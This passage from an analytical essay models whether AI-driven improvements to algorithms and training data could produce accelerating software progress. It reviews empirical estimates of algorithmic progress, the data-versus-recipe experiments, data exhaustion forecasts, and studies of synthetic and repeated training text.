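The remaining share comes from data. If the same research effort produced the improvements in data, r_Q is (1 − s) × *r*, and the two add up to *r*. So the usual one-variable model is the special case in which AI takes over all the work of improving data and does it as productively as people did.

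Davidson and Houlden's median for *r* is 1.2. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives an estimate of about 1.9 for language models, with a range of roughly 1.1 to 3.2. Values of a third and a half for *s* are worth trying, based on attempts to separate algorithms from data. The table also includes doubled values of *r*.

| *r* | *s* | r_A | Growth of software if people supply all new data | Share of data gains that AI must take over for acceleration |
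|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1/3 | 0.40 | 1.7 × *g* | 75% |
| 1.2 | 1/2 | 0.60 | 2.5 × *g* | 67% |
| 1.9 | 1/3 | 0.63 | 2.7 × *g* | 29% |
| 1.9 | 1/2 | 0.95 | 20 × *g* | 5% |
| 2.4 | 1/3 | 0.80 | 5 × *g* | 13% |
| 2.4 | 1/2 | 1.20 | accelerates | none |
| 3.8 | 1/3 | 1.27 | accelerates | none |
| 3.8 | 1/2 | 1.90 | accelerates | none |

With the published estimates, r_A is below 1 in all four combinations, so algorithms alone don't produce an explosion. Where r_A is 0.95, though, the uncertainty in either *r* or *s* could put it above 1. Algorithms alone are enough whenever *s* is larger than 1/r, which means they must have supplied at least 83% of past progress if *r* is 1.2, or at least 53% if *r* is 1.9.

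Doubling *r* tests how far the conclusion depends on that estimate. Davidson and Houlden already doubled their starting estimate to reach 1.2, so their reason can't justify a second doubling. Still, 2.4 is well inside their range, and it gives an r_A of 0.8 if a third of past progress came from algorithms. An *r* of 3.8 is above the top of Ho and Whitfill's range. A reader who thinks algorithms supplied only a third of past progress therefore needs a fairly high *r* to expect an explosion without better data.

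The last column allows for AI that can do some of the data work, which seems more likely than AI doing all of it or none. AI might filter text and build programming tasks but be unable to record how a surgeon works. If the kinds of data it can improve supplied a fraction *f* of past data gains, the relevant sum is r_A + f × r_Q. AI has to take over most of the data work if *r* is 1.2, but only 5% of it if *r* is 1.9 and the split between algorithms and data is even.

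Partial automation still matters when it falls short of those percentages. With an *r* of 1.2, an even split, and AI that can do half the data work, the sum is 0.9, so progress doesn't accelerate. But software eventually grows ten times as fast as the part of the data that still comes from people. If AI could do none of the data work, software would grow 2.5 times as fast.

### If algorithms and data are complements

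Multiplying A by Q lets either make up for the other, so a thousandfold gain in A still means a thousandfold gain in software even if the data doesn't change. This is plausible for small changes, since a filter that removes junk text should help a model whatever its design. It is harder to believe after several thousandfold gains, or for a skill that the data doesn't cover.

The formula that Cunningham and colleagues use for two algorithms that are both necessary offers an alternative:

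1/S = 1/A + 1/Q

Whichever of A and Q grows more slowly now limits software growth. If A and Q start equal and the data never improves, software can at most double, however high r_A is. If people improve the data at rate *g*, software can't grow faster than *g* in the long run, and it matches *g* only if r_A is above 1. If AI improves both, the return on each has to be above 1.

This weakens the case for an explosion less than it seems to, because it also changes how *r* is split. If both parts are necessary and have improved in step, each has grown as fast as software, so r_A and r_Q both equal *r* instead of dividing it between them. Under this assumption, an AI that can improve both parts still passes the test whenever *r* is above 1, but an AI that can't improve data fails it however large *r* is.

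*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a similar rule for two other aspects of AI progress. Tadepalli objects to treating research labour as a single quantity, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo an outstanding AI researcher. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work that each unit of compute does on those tasks. Running more copies of an AI doesn't help with tasks it can't do, and being able to do more tasks is of little use if a fixed workforce has to be spread across them. An explosion therefore requires the returns to both to be above 1.

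His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. When he draws the inputs at random from the ranges in the literature, 49% of the draws put both values above 1. He declines to treat this figure as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

Tadepalli doesn't separate data from algorithms, but the same arithmetic applies to his estimates. If data supplied more than about 7% of past efficiency progress and then stopped improving, the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to below 1. The capability return would stay above 1 if algorithms had supplied more than 29% of past capability growth, or more than about half using the median return from his random draws, 2.0. His estimates therefore leave much less margin for a data shortage that limits efficiency than for one that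 limits capability. A lack of the better data that lets a small model match a large one would limit efficiency, while missing records of research judgement would mainly limit capability.

### Who does the data work

The formula r_A = s × r uses only the growth of algorithms and of research effort, so it doesn't depend on how past data was produced. The formula for r_Q does depend on this, because it assumes that the researchers who improved algorithms also improved data. In practice, AI companies bought much of their data from outside specialists.

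The returns to that work depend on how fast the specialist workforce grew. Suppose research effort tripled each year while the work going into data grew ninefold. Each doubling of data work then produced half as many doublings of data as the usual calculation implies. In the example with an *r* of 1.2 and an even split, r_Q falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the sum from 1.2 to 0.9. If data work grew more slowly than research, r_Q would be higher instead. Estimating r_Q therefore requires a record of data work over time, which counts of research staff can't replace.

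Dividing the AI workforce between algorithms and data after automation is a smaller problem. If half the AIs work on each and λ is 0.3, each growth rate is about 19% lower than it would be with the full workforce. As long as the division stays the same, it changes only the constants and does not move the threshold.

### Making data on a fixed number of chips

If AI spends a fixed share of the chips on making synthetic data, only the model's constants change. The threshold moves only if the compute needed for each improvement keeps rising.

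Suppose that every time Q doubles, the next unit of data work takes twice as much computation. Better software offsets part of this increase, and the rest has the same effect as raising β_Q by λ. In the running example, β_Q rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and r_Q falls from 0.6 to 0.375. The sum is then 0.975, just too low for acceleration. So a fixed number of chips doesn't by itself prevent AI from supplying its own data, but when *r* starts at 1.2, a steady rise in the computation needed per example can be enough to prevent acceleration.

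A shortage of chips for experiments could undermine both loops. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on how easily research labour can replace compute. If the two are strong enough complements, fixed compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress then accelerates only if each discovery makes the next one easier, and in that case human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI. Splitting software into algorithms and data does not remove this limit. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how replaceable compute is, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the results were inconclusive.

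A fixed number of chips might also limit algorithms more than data, if algorithmic improvements are the main ones that depend on larger training runs. Suppose that this halves r_A and leaves r_Q unchanged. With an *r* of 1.9 split evenly, r_A falls from 0.95 to 0.475 and r_Q stays at 0.95, so the sum is about 1.4 and progress still accelerates. If data gains depended on scale just as much, the sum would be 0.95, which is too low for progress to accelerate.

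### The time it takes to go round the loop

In the equations, better data raises research effort immediately. In practice, a company has to generate the data, check it and train a model on it before any AI researcher benefits. Ord calls the time that one round of this feedback loop takes the generation time. He argues that even with larger improvements in each round, growth can approach a vertical line only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

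The minimum time needed to make a dataset and train on it hardly matters at the speeds in the example, because even the second thousandfold gain takes six months, but it would matter later. If that minimum were two weeks, each doubling of software that depended on new data would also take at least two weeks, unless a single round brought more than one doubling. Progress could still speed up for many rounds before reaching that limit. Algorithms that improve how a model is run, without retraining it, could have a much shorter generation time than data.

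## Measurements of how much past progress came from data

The worked model depends heavily on *s*, the share of past software progress that came from algorithms instead of data. In August 2025, Beren Millidge argued that this share is smaller than most forecasters assume. In his experience, few recent changes to training methods had a large effect, and better data mattered far more than most of them. He compared Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. The two have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs much better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much closer to the tasks used to test models. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He suspects that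 Llama 2 is still better at recalling obscure web content, such as forum posts from 2008, which the tests don't cover.

The comparison doesn't isolate data quality. Qwen3's dataset was bigger as well as better targeted, and training on more text takes more compute, so some of the gain probably comes from scale. Millidge described his argument as a view from experience, without detailed evidence. He proposed testing it by training a 2022 architecture and a 2025 architecture on datasets from both years, with compute fixed, to see whether changing the architecture or the dataset matters more. He expected the dataset to matter more. At the time, most of the available estimates came from statistical analyses of published models' results.

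### Statistical estimates from published models

These studies start with a list of models that gives each one's date, test result, compute or parameter count, and amount of training data. Later models usually do better than earlier ones with the same resources, and the researchers attribute the difference to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth that remains after accounting for inputs such as labour and machines. Because the lists include the amount of data but not its quality, gains from better data are counted as algorithmic progress, along with the effects of anything else the lists omit.

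In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) applied the method to models that classify photographs. In their equation, accuracy depends on "effective compute" and "effective data", each of which grows with the actual amount used and with the calendar year. They found that innovations doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They estimated that effective data grew about 38% a year, but the interval ran from −47% to 134%, so they couldn't rule out zero growth. Compute-augmenting innovations, which raise effective compute, explained between 4 and 11 times as much of the improvement as data-augmenting ones.

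These results do not show that better data contributed little. Data-augmenting progress means that a model learns as much from its examples as an older model would have learned from a larger number. This can happen because the algorithm needs less data, as when a new training method gets as much from 1,000 photographs as the old one got from 2,000. It can also happen because the data is better, as when researchers keep the old method but choose 1,000 photographs that teach it as much as 2,000 did before. The statistical model gives the same estimate in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. The vision results are also weak evidence about what better data can do, because several of the best-known models on the list, including AlexNet and ResNet50, used the same amount of training data.

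Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, a penalty for predicting the next piece of text badly, on standard collections of Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. Their starting point was a known relationship between loss (L) and the resources used in training:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

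N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that no model could avoid, the next term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the last is the extra loss from too little text. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow every year. If the factor for D doubles, a model needs half as much text to keep the last term the same. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the growth rates of the two factors add up to the growth rate of compute efficiency.

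Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. If that trend held from 2014 to 2023, compute efficiency improved about 22,000-fold. They advise caution about this figure because they never observed a gain even half as large between models in their dataset.

Between a simple network from 2012 and GPT-3, data efficiency accounted for about 17% of the improvement in performance, parameter efficiency for about 2%, and larger models and datasets for the rest. Data efficiency therefore made up about nine-tenths of the algorithmic improvement (data and parameter efficiency combined), which seems to support Davidson.

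The support is weak, however. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho added that the division of the gain between data and parameters was unreliable. Its confidence intervals were very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters. The estimate of total progress was much more stable.

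#### Whitfill's objection

Even the total may be wrong. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that Ho and colleagues' equation treats all developers as having the same algorithms in a given year. In practice, some have better algorithms than others, and developers consider how good their algorithms are when deciding how much data and compute to use.

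If companies with better methods tend to use smaller datasets, their models can match or beat those of competitors with much more data. A statistical model fitted to their results then underestimates the value of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. The error goes the other way if companies with better methods tend to have larger datasets. Whitfill simulated both cases with true progress of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between good methods and large datasets reduced the estimated rate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%.

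There is some evidence that the real error is large. Other researchers had found in controlled experiments that β, the exponent that describes how much extra data helps, was about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04. Because the calculation divides by this exponent, a value nine times too small makes the growth rate nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole trend, a gain of threefold a year would shrink to about 13% a year. However, Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the low exponent to the size of the models in their list. Whitfill's recommendation to run experiments in which researchers choose the compute or the algorithms themselves was the more lasting part of the criticism.

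Ho wrote in the Epoch AI review that the objection might be devastating. Updated data had widened the interval around his 2024 estimate of threefold a year to between 1.5 and 64 times. The intervals for all the published estimates he reviewed ran from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Some simple methods give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 244 million times a year.

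Ho still thinks that software progress is fast, because different methods lead to the same conclusion. One of the studies he reviewed, which Whitfill co-wrote, also estimated threefold a year. Ho's own guess is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

He finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone could have produced this. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would imply a millionfold gain, yet their designs aren't very different. He suggests that better data also contributed, and that a few old algorithms became more valuable as training runs grew.

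Ho's best example for data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, and Ho notes that leaving it out makes distillation and synthetic data look more efficient than they are. The omitted compute would matter in a software-driven explosion, where a company has to train both models on the same chips.

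### Experiments on algorithms

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to try to explain the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations saved less than half of the compute. At this scale, all the changes they tested together made a model only 7.9 times as efficient as one built with the methods of the early 2010s. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement, so the gains partly overlapped.

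Gundlach and colleagues found much bigger gains when they compared architectures at several sizes. Before 2017, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which the transformer has since replaced. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage grows with the size of the training run. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of loss, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower level. The researchers estimate that the transformer was about 350 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM at the compute typical of notable models in 2023. An improvement is called scale-dependent if its compute efficiency gain grows with the amount of compute.

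Gundlach and colleagues attribute the other large gain, 3.7 times by 2023, to a new rule for allocating compute, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model that introduced it. A developer with 100 times as much compute would use about ten times as much text under this rule, compared with about 3.5 times under the earlier one, which put most of the increase into a bigger model. Chinchilla scaling counts as an algorithmic improvement, but it increased the demand for data, and a developer can benefit from it only if the extra text exists.

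The first version of the paper, from November 2025, accounted for a factor of 6,930 of the 22,000-fold gain, leaving a factor of about 3.2 unexplained. A 2026 revision accounts for a factor of 3,360, leaving about 6.5 unexplained. In both versions, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule supply nearly nine-tenths of the explained gain, measured in doublings.

#### Why the gap doesn't measure data

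The unexplained factor is a poor measure of data's contribution, for several reasons. If it were all due to data, better data would have contributed at most a factor of 6.5 over about a decade, much less than Millidge's argument suggests. The simplest problem is that the size of the gap is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used about 10^17 or 10^18 arithmetic operations, and they extrapolated the results to about 10^22. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer trends were 25% smaller or larger, the total they explain would range from a factor of 485 to 35,860. The gap would then range from a factor of 45 to below 1, which would leave nothing unexplained.

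A more basic problem is that loss can miss improvements in data. If a developer adds thousands of worked solutions to a training set, the model may become much better at mathematics without getting better at predicting Wikipedia text. A study that measures loss on Wikipedia would then record no progress. If Millidge is right, Llama 2 may even predict an average web page better than Qwen3 does, in which case loss on web pages would rank the weaker model first. Measuring each model's loss on the kind of data it was trained on doesn't help, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others.

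The 22,000-fold figure is also based on loss, so it may include little of the benefit from better data. Gundlach and colleagues also trained all their models on samples of the same collection of web text, so differences in data quality couldn't have affected their experimental results. To get an idea of how much better data helps, they relied on a 2024 comparison of datasets by other researchers, who reported a tenfold efficiency gain for their own new dataset. Most of the older web datasets in that comparison were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues considered the evidence on data too uncertain to include in their total.

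Some readers took the paper as evidence about data. One of the co-authors later replied that the team had never claimed that data fills the gap or explains the improvement in what models can do. The paper measures progress by loss, which has no simple relationship to performance on useful tasks, and its measure leaves out important changes such as training a model to follow instructions. The co-author personally thought the results would be just as interesting if the total were wrong by a factor of ten. The findings that matter are that much of the apparent progress needed larger training runs, and that scale-dependence makes the usual measure behave strangely.

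The paper gives the example of a series of models that all use the same modern design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. A developer could therefore measure rapid "algorithmic progress" for years by increasing its training compute, without discovering anything new.

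Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the original version of the paper to estimate how much efficiency would have improved between 2017 and 2025 on a fixed amount of compute. The measured gain would have been about 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the smaller gain comes from the transformer. Other algorithms that work at a fixed scale did very little to lower loss, so data could explain more of the improvement in what models can do.

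### Old and new recipes on old and new data

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, and J. Han published an experiment very similar to the one Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public dataset. A recipe covers the model's architecture and training method, including how the weights are adjusted.

The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the 2019 dataset was OpenWebText, which contained about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 recipe was that of OLMo 2, an open model, and the dataset was UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole internet and uses a trained filter to predict which pages will improve a model.

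Patel and Han trained models from scratch on combinations of these recipes and datasets, with five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. For each combination and budget, they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text. They used the same context length and tokenizer for every model. Since loss on different datasets isn't comparable, they judged the models by OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They expressed each improvement in these scores as a compute efficiency gain.

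| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data only | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Newer model recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both, if the separate gains multiplied | 44× | 1.88× |
| Both, as measured | about 15× | 1.57× |

The data gain was more than three times as large as the recipe gain, as Millidge had predicted. The recipe figure is also broadly consistent with work on algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues found that several of the main changes made to transformers after 2017 together improved efficiency by only about a third. The 2019 recipe was already a transformer, so the period that Patel and Han studied excludes the switch to transformers, the largest algorithmic gain of the past decade.

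#### How to divide a gain of 15

The joint gain is only about a third of the product of the separate gains. Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the difference, because Patel and Han's error bars for the joint gain run from 1.49 to 1.65 times a year, or roughly 11 to 20 times in total. The gains from newer data and newer recipes seem to overlap, and the share attributed to each depends on which improvement comes first.

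The total gain of 15 times is 3.9 doublings. If the separate gains both start from the 2019 combination, improving the data first gives 3.6 doublings and leaves 0.3 for the recipe, while improving the recipe first gives 1.9 and leaves 2.0 for the data. Algorithms therefore account for 8% of the progress in one order and 48% in the other. Averaging over the possible orders, a standard method that both of the older statistical studies used, gives 28%. That is a little below the lower of the two values of *s* in the worked model, but the experiment is compatible with a share anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half.

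Patel and Han describe the gains from data and models as mostly independent, based on the test scores of all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at a budget of about 3 × 10^18 operations. Adding a fixed bonus for the recipe to a fixed bonus for the dataset explains 88% of the variation in those scores. However, test scores can add up this way even when the corresponding savings in compute don't multiply, and Patel and Han trained each combination only once. The result is good evidence that newer data helps old recipes as well as new ones, but it doesn't justify a precise split of the compute savings between data and recipes.

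The separate gains are also uncertain. Results can be sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Patel and Han tuned it for only a limited number of model sizes, and they think the true uncertainty about recipes is larger than their error bars. One newer recipe, GPT-NeoX, did worse than GPT-2 at the largest budget, though it had done better at smaller ones.

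In a rougher calculation, data accounts for a smaller majority of the progress, or for less than half. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, considers nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The essay suggests that the drop might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from using the chips better, and 8 from better data.

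If hardware is excluded, data would account for about 45% of the doublings, or 56% if the use of chips is excluded too. The essay's author, who has never trained a language model, chose these factors to show that a plausible story fits the total, so they aren't measurements. They do show that an even split is compatible with an observed cost reduction.

#### What "better" data was better at

The OLMES tests favor some kinds of data over others. The Pile, one of the older datasets in the experiment, combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents, court opinions and parliamentary debates. It did much worse than OpenWebText, which is smaller and came out earlier. Patel and Han weren't surprised, since reading patents probably doesn't help much with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A test of legal or medical knowledge might have reversed the order.

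The 12-fold gain is therefore a gain on tests of this kind. Millidge expected this, because by "high quality" he means data that matches the tasks people care about, which in practice are often the tests. The difference between general and targeted improvement matters for a growth model, because data that makes an AI model better at school-level questions could raise its score a great deal but do little for its ability to choose the next experiment in AI research. Coding or problem-solving tests would probably have favoured different datasets and might have produced a different ratio.

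### Would the result hold for larger models?

Patel and Han's largest training run used 10^19 operations. According to Forethought, the largest runs now use about 10^26, or ten million times as many. Two kinds of evidence suggest that at that scale, data selection matters less and algorithms matter more.

A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits from training on only the best pages. A large model can learn from more text, and a strict filter may leave so little that training has to repeat the same pages many times. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports how the best filter changes with compute for two collections of web text. The fitted trends imply that a developer using 10^19 operations for training should keep only about the best 3% of either collection. At 10^23 operations, the share to keep rises to about 10% of one collection and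 30% of the other.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) covers the case where compute is plentiful and text is scarce, and finds that training on the full, unfiltered collection eventually gives better results than training on the filtered versions it tested. The advantage of a well-filtered dataset at 10^19 operations may therefore be much smaller, or absent, in the largest runs. Good data would still have value, but the 12-fold figure is not a reliable estimate for a current frontier model.

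Small experiments also understate how much algorithms contributed. Patel and Han believe that model research in this period contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible, because it kept them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A comparison at 10^19 operations can't measure this benefit.

Some other innovations become more valuable with scale. One is the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at a factor of two, but Forethought cites two studies with higher estimates, one of a 20-fold gain at 10^20 operations and the other of a sevenfold gain at 10^22. Those two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute.

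Both effects mean the experiment probably overstates data's share of *pretraining* progress at the frontier. Data's share of all progress is harder to judge because the experiment leaves out post-training, which produced much of the recent improvement. Those gains came both from expert demonstrations and RL environments and from the training methods that use them, and no one has published a comparable experiment that separates the two. Ho notes in the Epoch AI review that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

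Patel makes a more indirect case in *The sample efficiency black hole*. Developers of open models have stayed only about four months behind the leading companies. He argues that this would be difficult if progress came mostly from secret training methods, whereas anyone with access to a leading model can collect its answers and train on them. This short lag suggests that data is important, but it isn't enough to calculate data's share of progress, because ideas about training also spread between companies.

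### Selection and supply

Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Over the six years, researchers learned to extract text more cleanly and to recognise the pages that help a model most. The experiment measures the benefit of this better extraction and selection, but not the benefit of adding information that the web never contained.

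The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could do this kind of work by trying out filters on small models. Automation could therefore speed it up a great deal. But the work draws on a fixed stock of pages, and much of the gain may be impossible to repeat, however many researchers there are.

Patel and Han didn't test any of the methods that could enlarge the stock of training data, such as buying work from experts or generating synthetic text. They suggest an experiment that would start with a small collection of excellent data and compare training on the same text several times with training on new text that a model writes based on it.

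## Experiments with training text written by models

Researchers had already run experiments much like the one Patel and Han suggested, because they expected developers to run out of human-written text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted that training would use up the high-quality text by 2024. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) later revised the date to about 2028. In the meantime, other researchers had found that a model could learn more from carefully filtered web pages than from collections of books and papers, and that it could be trained on the same text several times without much harm.

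The revised estimate starts from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index, which would contain about 510 trillion tokens at average page length, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues assume that between 10% and 40% of web text is good enough for training and that training on it repeatedly can make it worth up to five times as much. Keeping a fifth of the text and counting it three times, for example, gives about 300 trillion tokens, which is their central estimate of the "effective stock". Their 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year, so they expected developers to exhaust the stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

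Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still cites that range. It also notes that several leading companies have stopped disclosing the size of their training sets, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how close they are.

These dates assume that training runs keep growing. According to Villalobos and colleagues, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of 5 × 10^28 operations with the usual balance between model size and text, which is about 100 times as many operations as the largest publicly known runs used. If the stock of chips stopped growing near its present level, demand for text would level off long before it reached the supply. Running out of web text is therefore mainly a problem for the run-up to an explosion. During the explosion, a developer is more likely to lack good text on a particular subject, and experiments with small collections of text are informative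 about that kind of shortage.

### What a model can add to a text

In rephrasing, a developer gives a model a web page and asks for the same content in another form, such as an encyclopedia article. The model changes the wording and arrangement but takes all the facts from the page. For example, Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, start with a sentence about the Delphi method, which the American military developed in the 1950s. Their system turns it into a question about the method's origin, followed by the answer.

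A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that rewording a dataset can't add information about the world to it. But a model may still learn from the second wording what it missed in the first, because training doesn't extract everything a text contains.

A developer can also have a model write new documents from a small source corpus. If the source is only a list of keywords, it determines little beyond the topic, and the explanations and examples come from what the model learned in its own training, including mistakes. Some methods take more from the source. For example, a model can read a document and write out the reasoning that leads from the first half to the second, so the conclusion comes from the document and the intermediate steps come from the model.

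In distillation, most of what the "student" model learns may be new to it, but its stronger "teacher" already knew it.

A rephrasing model often adds material that is not in the source. When Yu and Xiong asked an ordinary model with a billion parameters to turn web pages into questions and answers, only 35% of the results were faithful to the page. In 57% of cases, the answer was wrong or had no support in the source. After they trained the model to use only information from the page, 96% of the results were faithful.

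### Model collapse

The best-known warning about training on model-written text came from Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in 2024. They studied models trained on the output of the previous generation and found that rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case the next model can't learn about it from them or pass it on. Over many generations, the text becomes more uniform and errors accumulate.

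Later that year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that a developer could avoid collapse by keeping the real data and adding the synthetic text to it. But Stanford HAI observes that this prevents the damage without necessarily improving the model. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, point out that Gerstgrasser's comparisons held neither compute nor the amount of data constant.

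Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested synthetic text on a much larger scale. They trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. Some models trained only on unfiltered web pages. Others trained on web pages that a 7-billion-parameter model rephrased, or on "textbooks" that it wrote from keywords and outlines, and many trained on a mixture.

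Models trained on rephrased text alone did no better than those trained on web pages. But when the training set was large, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster. Training on textbooks alone gave clearly worse results. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mixture with two-thirds textbooks never did.

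Kang and colleagues conclude that rephrased text showed no sign of collapse, while model-written textbooks showed some of the predicted pattern. This fits the fact that a rephrased page is still based on something a person wrote. However, they tested only one generation, so the experiment can't rule out damage that builds up slowly over many generations. In a self-improvement loop, each new model might write part of the training text for the next, perhaps dozens of times.

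The 5-to-10-fold figure comes from a comparison with unfiltered web pages. Having a model rewrite a messy page in clear English improves the data in some of the same ways as filtering, so a developer who already filters well would presumably gain less. Every model in the comparison also had as much fresh web text as it needed, so the result doesn't show what a developer should do once that text runs out.

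### Repeating the same text

The simplest response to a shortage of training text is to train on the same text again. The first few passes help almost as much as new text would, but later passes help less and eventually do harm. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) attributes this to a shift from generalising to memorising. The model gets better at reciting its training text and worse at predicting text it hasn't seen.

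How soon this happens depends on the training method. In the 2025 study, Kim and colleagues used only 200 million tokens of web text, roughly the length of 2,000 novels, and asked how good a model they could train with unlimited compute. With standard methods, more passes over the text and bigger models stopped helping fairly soon, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

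They then made two changes. First, they used much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's weights towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best value for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, bigger models did better again. Second, they trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model starts from different random weights and seems to pick up somewhat different patterns.

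Kim and colleagues found that the standard method would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match their best single model, and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five models. By extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models, they put the limit at 5.17 times. They found similar gains when they repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens, so the improvement may carry over to larger collections.

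These gains come entirely from needing less data, because no outside text or model was involved, but they required far more compute. Each of the five models in the ensemble had about 140 times as many parameters as developers normally use for that amount of text. If each made 16 passes over the text, as the study's rule for ensembles implies, the five together used roughly 11,000 times the compute of one pass with a normal-sized model. That might be worthwhile for a small collection of valuable text, but it would be infeasible for a whole pretraining set when the number of chips is fixed.

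Kim and colleagues also tried the method on mathematics, starting from an existing model with 3 billion parameters. This setup is closer to the situation of a company that has a capable model but too little text on one subject. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens, with the original settings, averaged 39.2%. Some of the ensemble's advantage came from better settings.

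### Rewriting instead of repeating

Two studies from 2026 directly compare rewriting training text with repeating it. Yu and Xiong trained models on a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. One group of models trained on this text repeatedly until they stopped improving. For another group, a model with a billion parameters kept generating new versions of the same documents, as rephrased prose and in other forms such as questions and answers.

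Yu and Xiong trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for writing well, staying faithful to the source, and producing text from which the new model could still learn. Whenever the new model stopped improving, they updated the rewriting model and had it rewrite the original documents again. The next table shows how much fresh text, used once in training, would have given the same test results.

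| Parameters | Human text available (tokens) | Value when repeated | Value when rewritten | Gain from rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2× |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7× |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4× |

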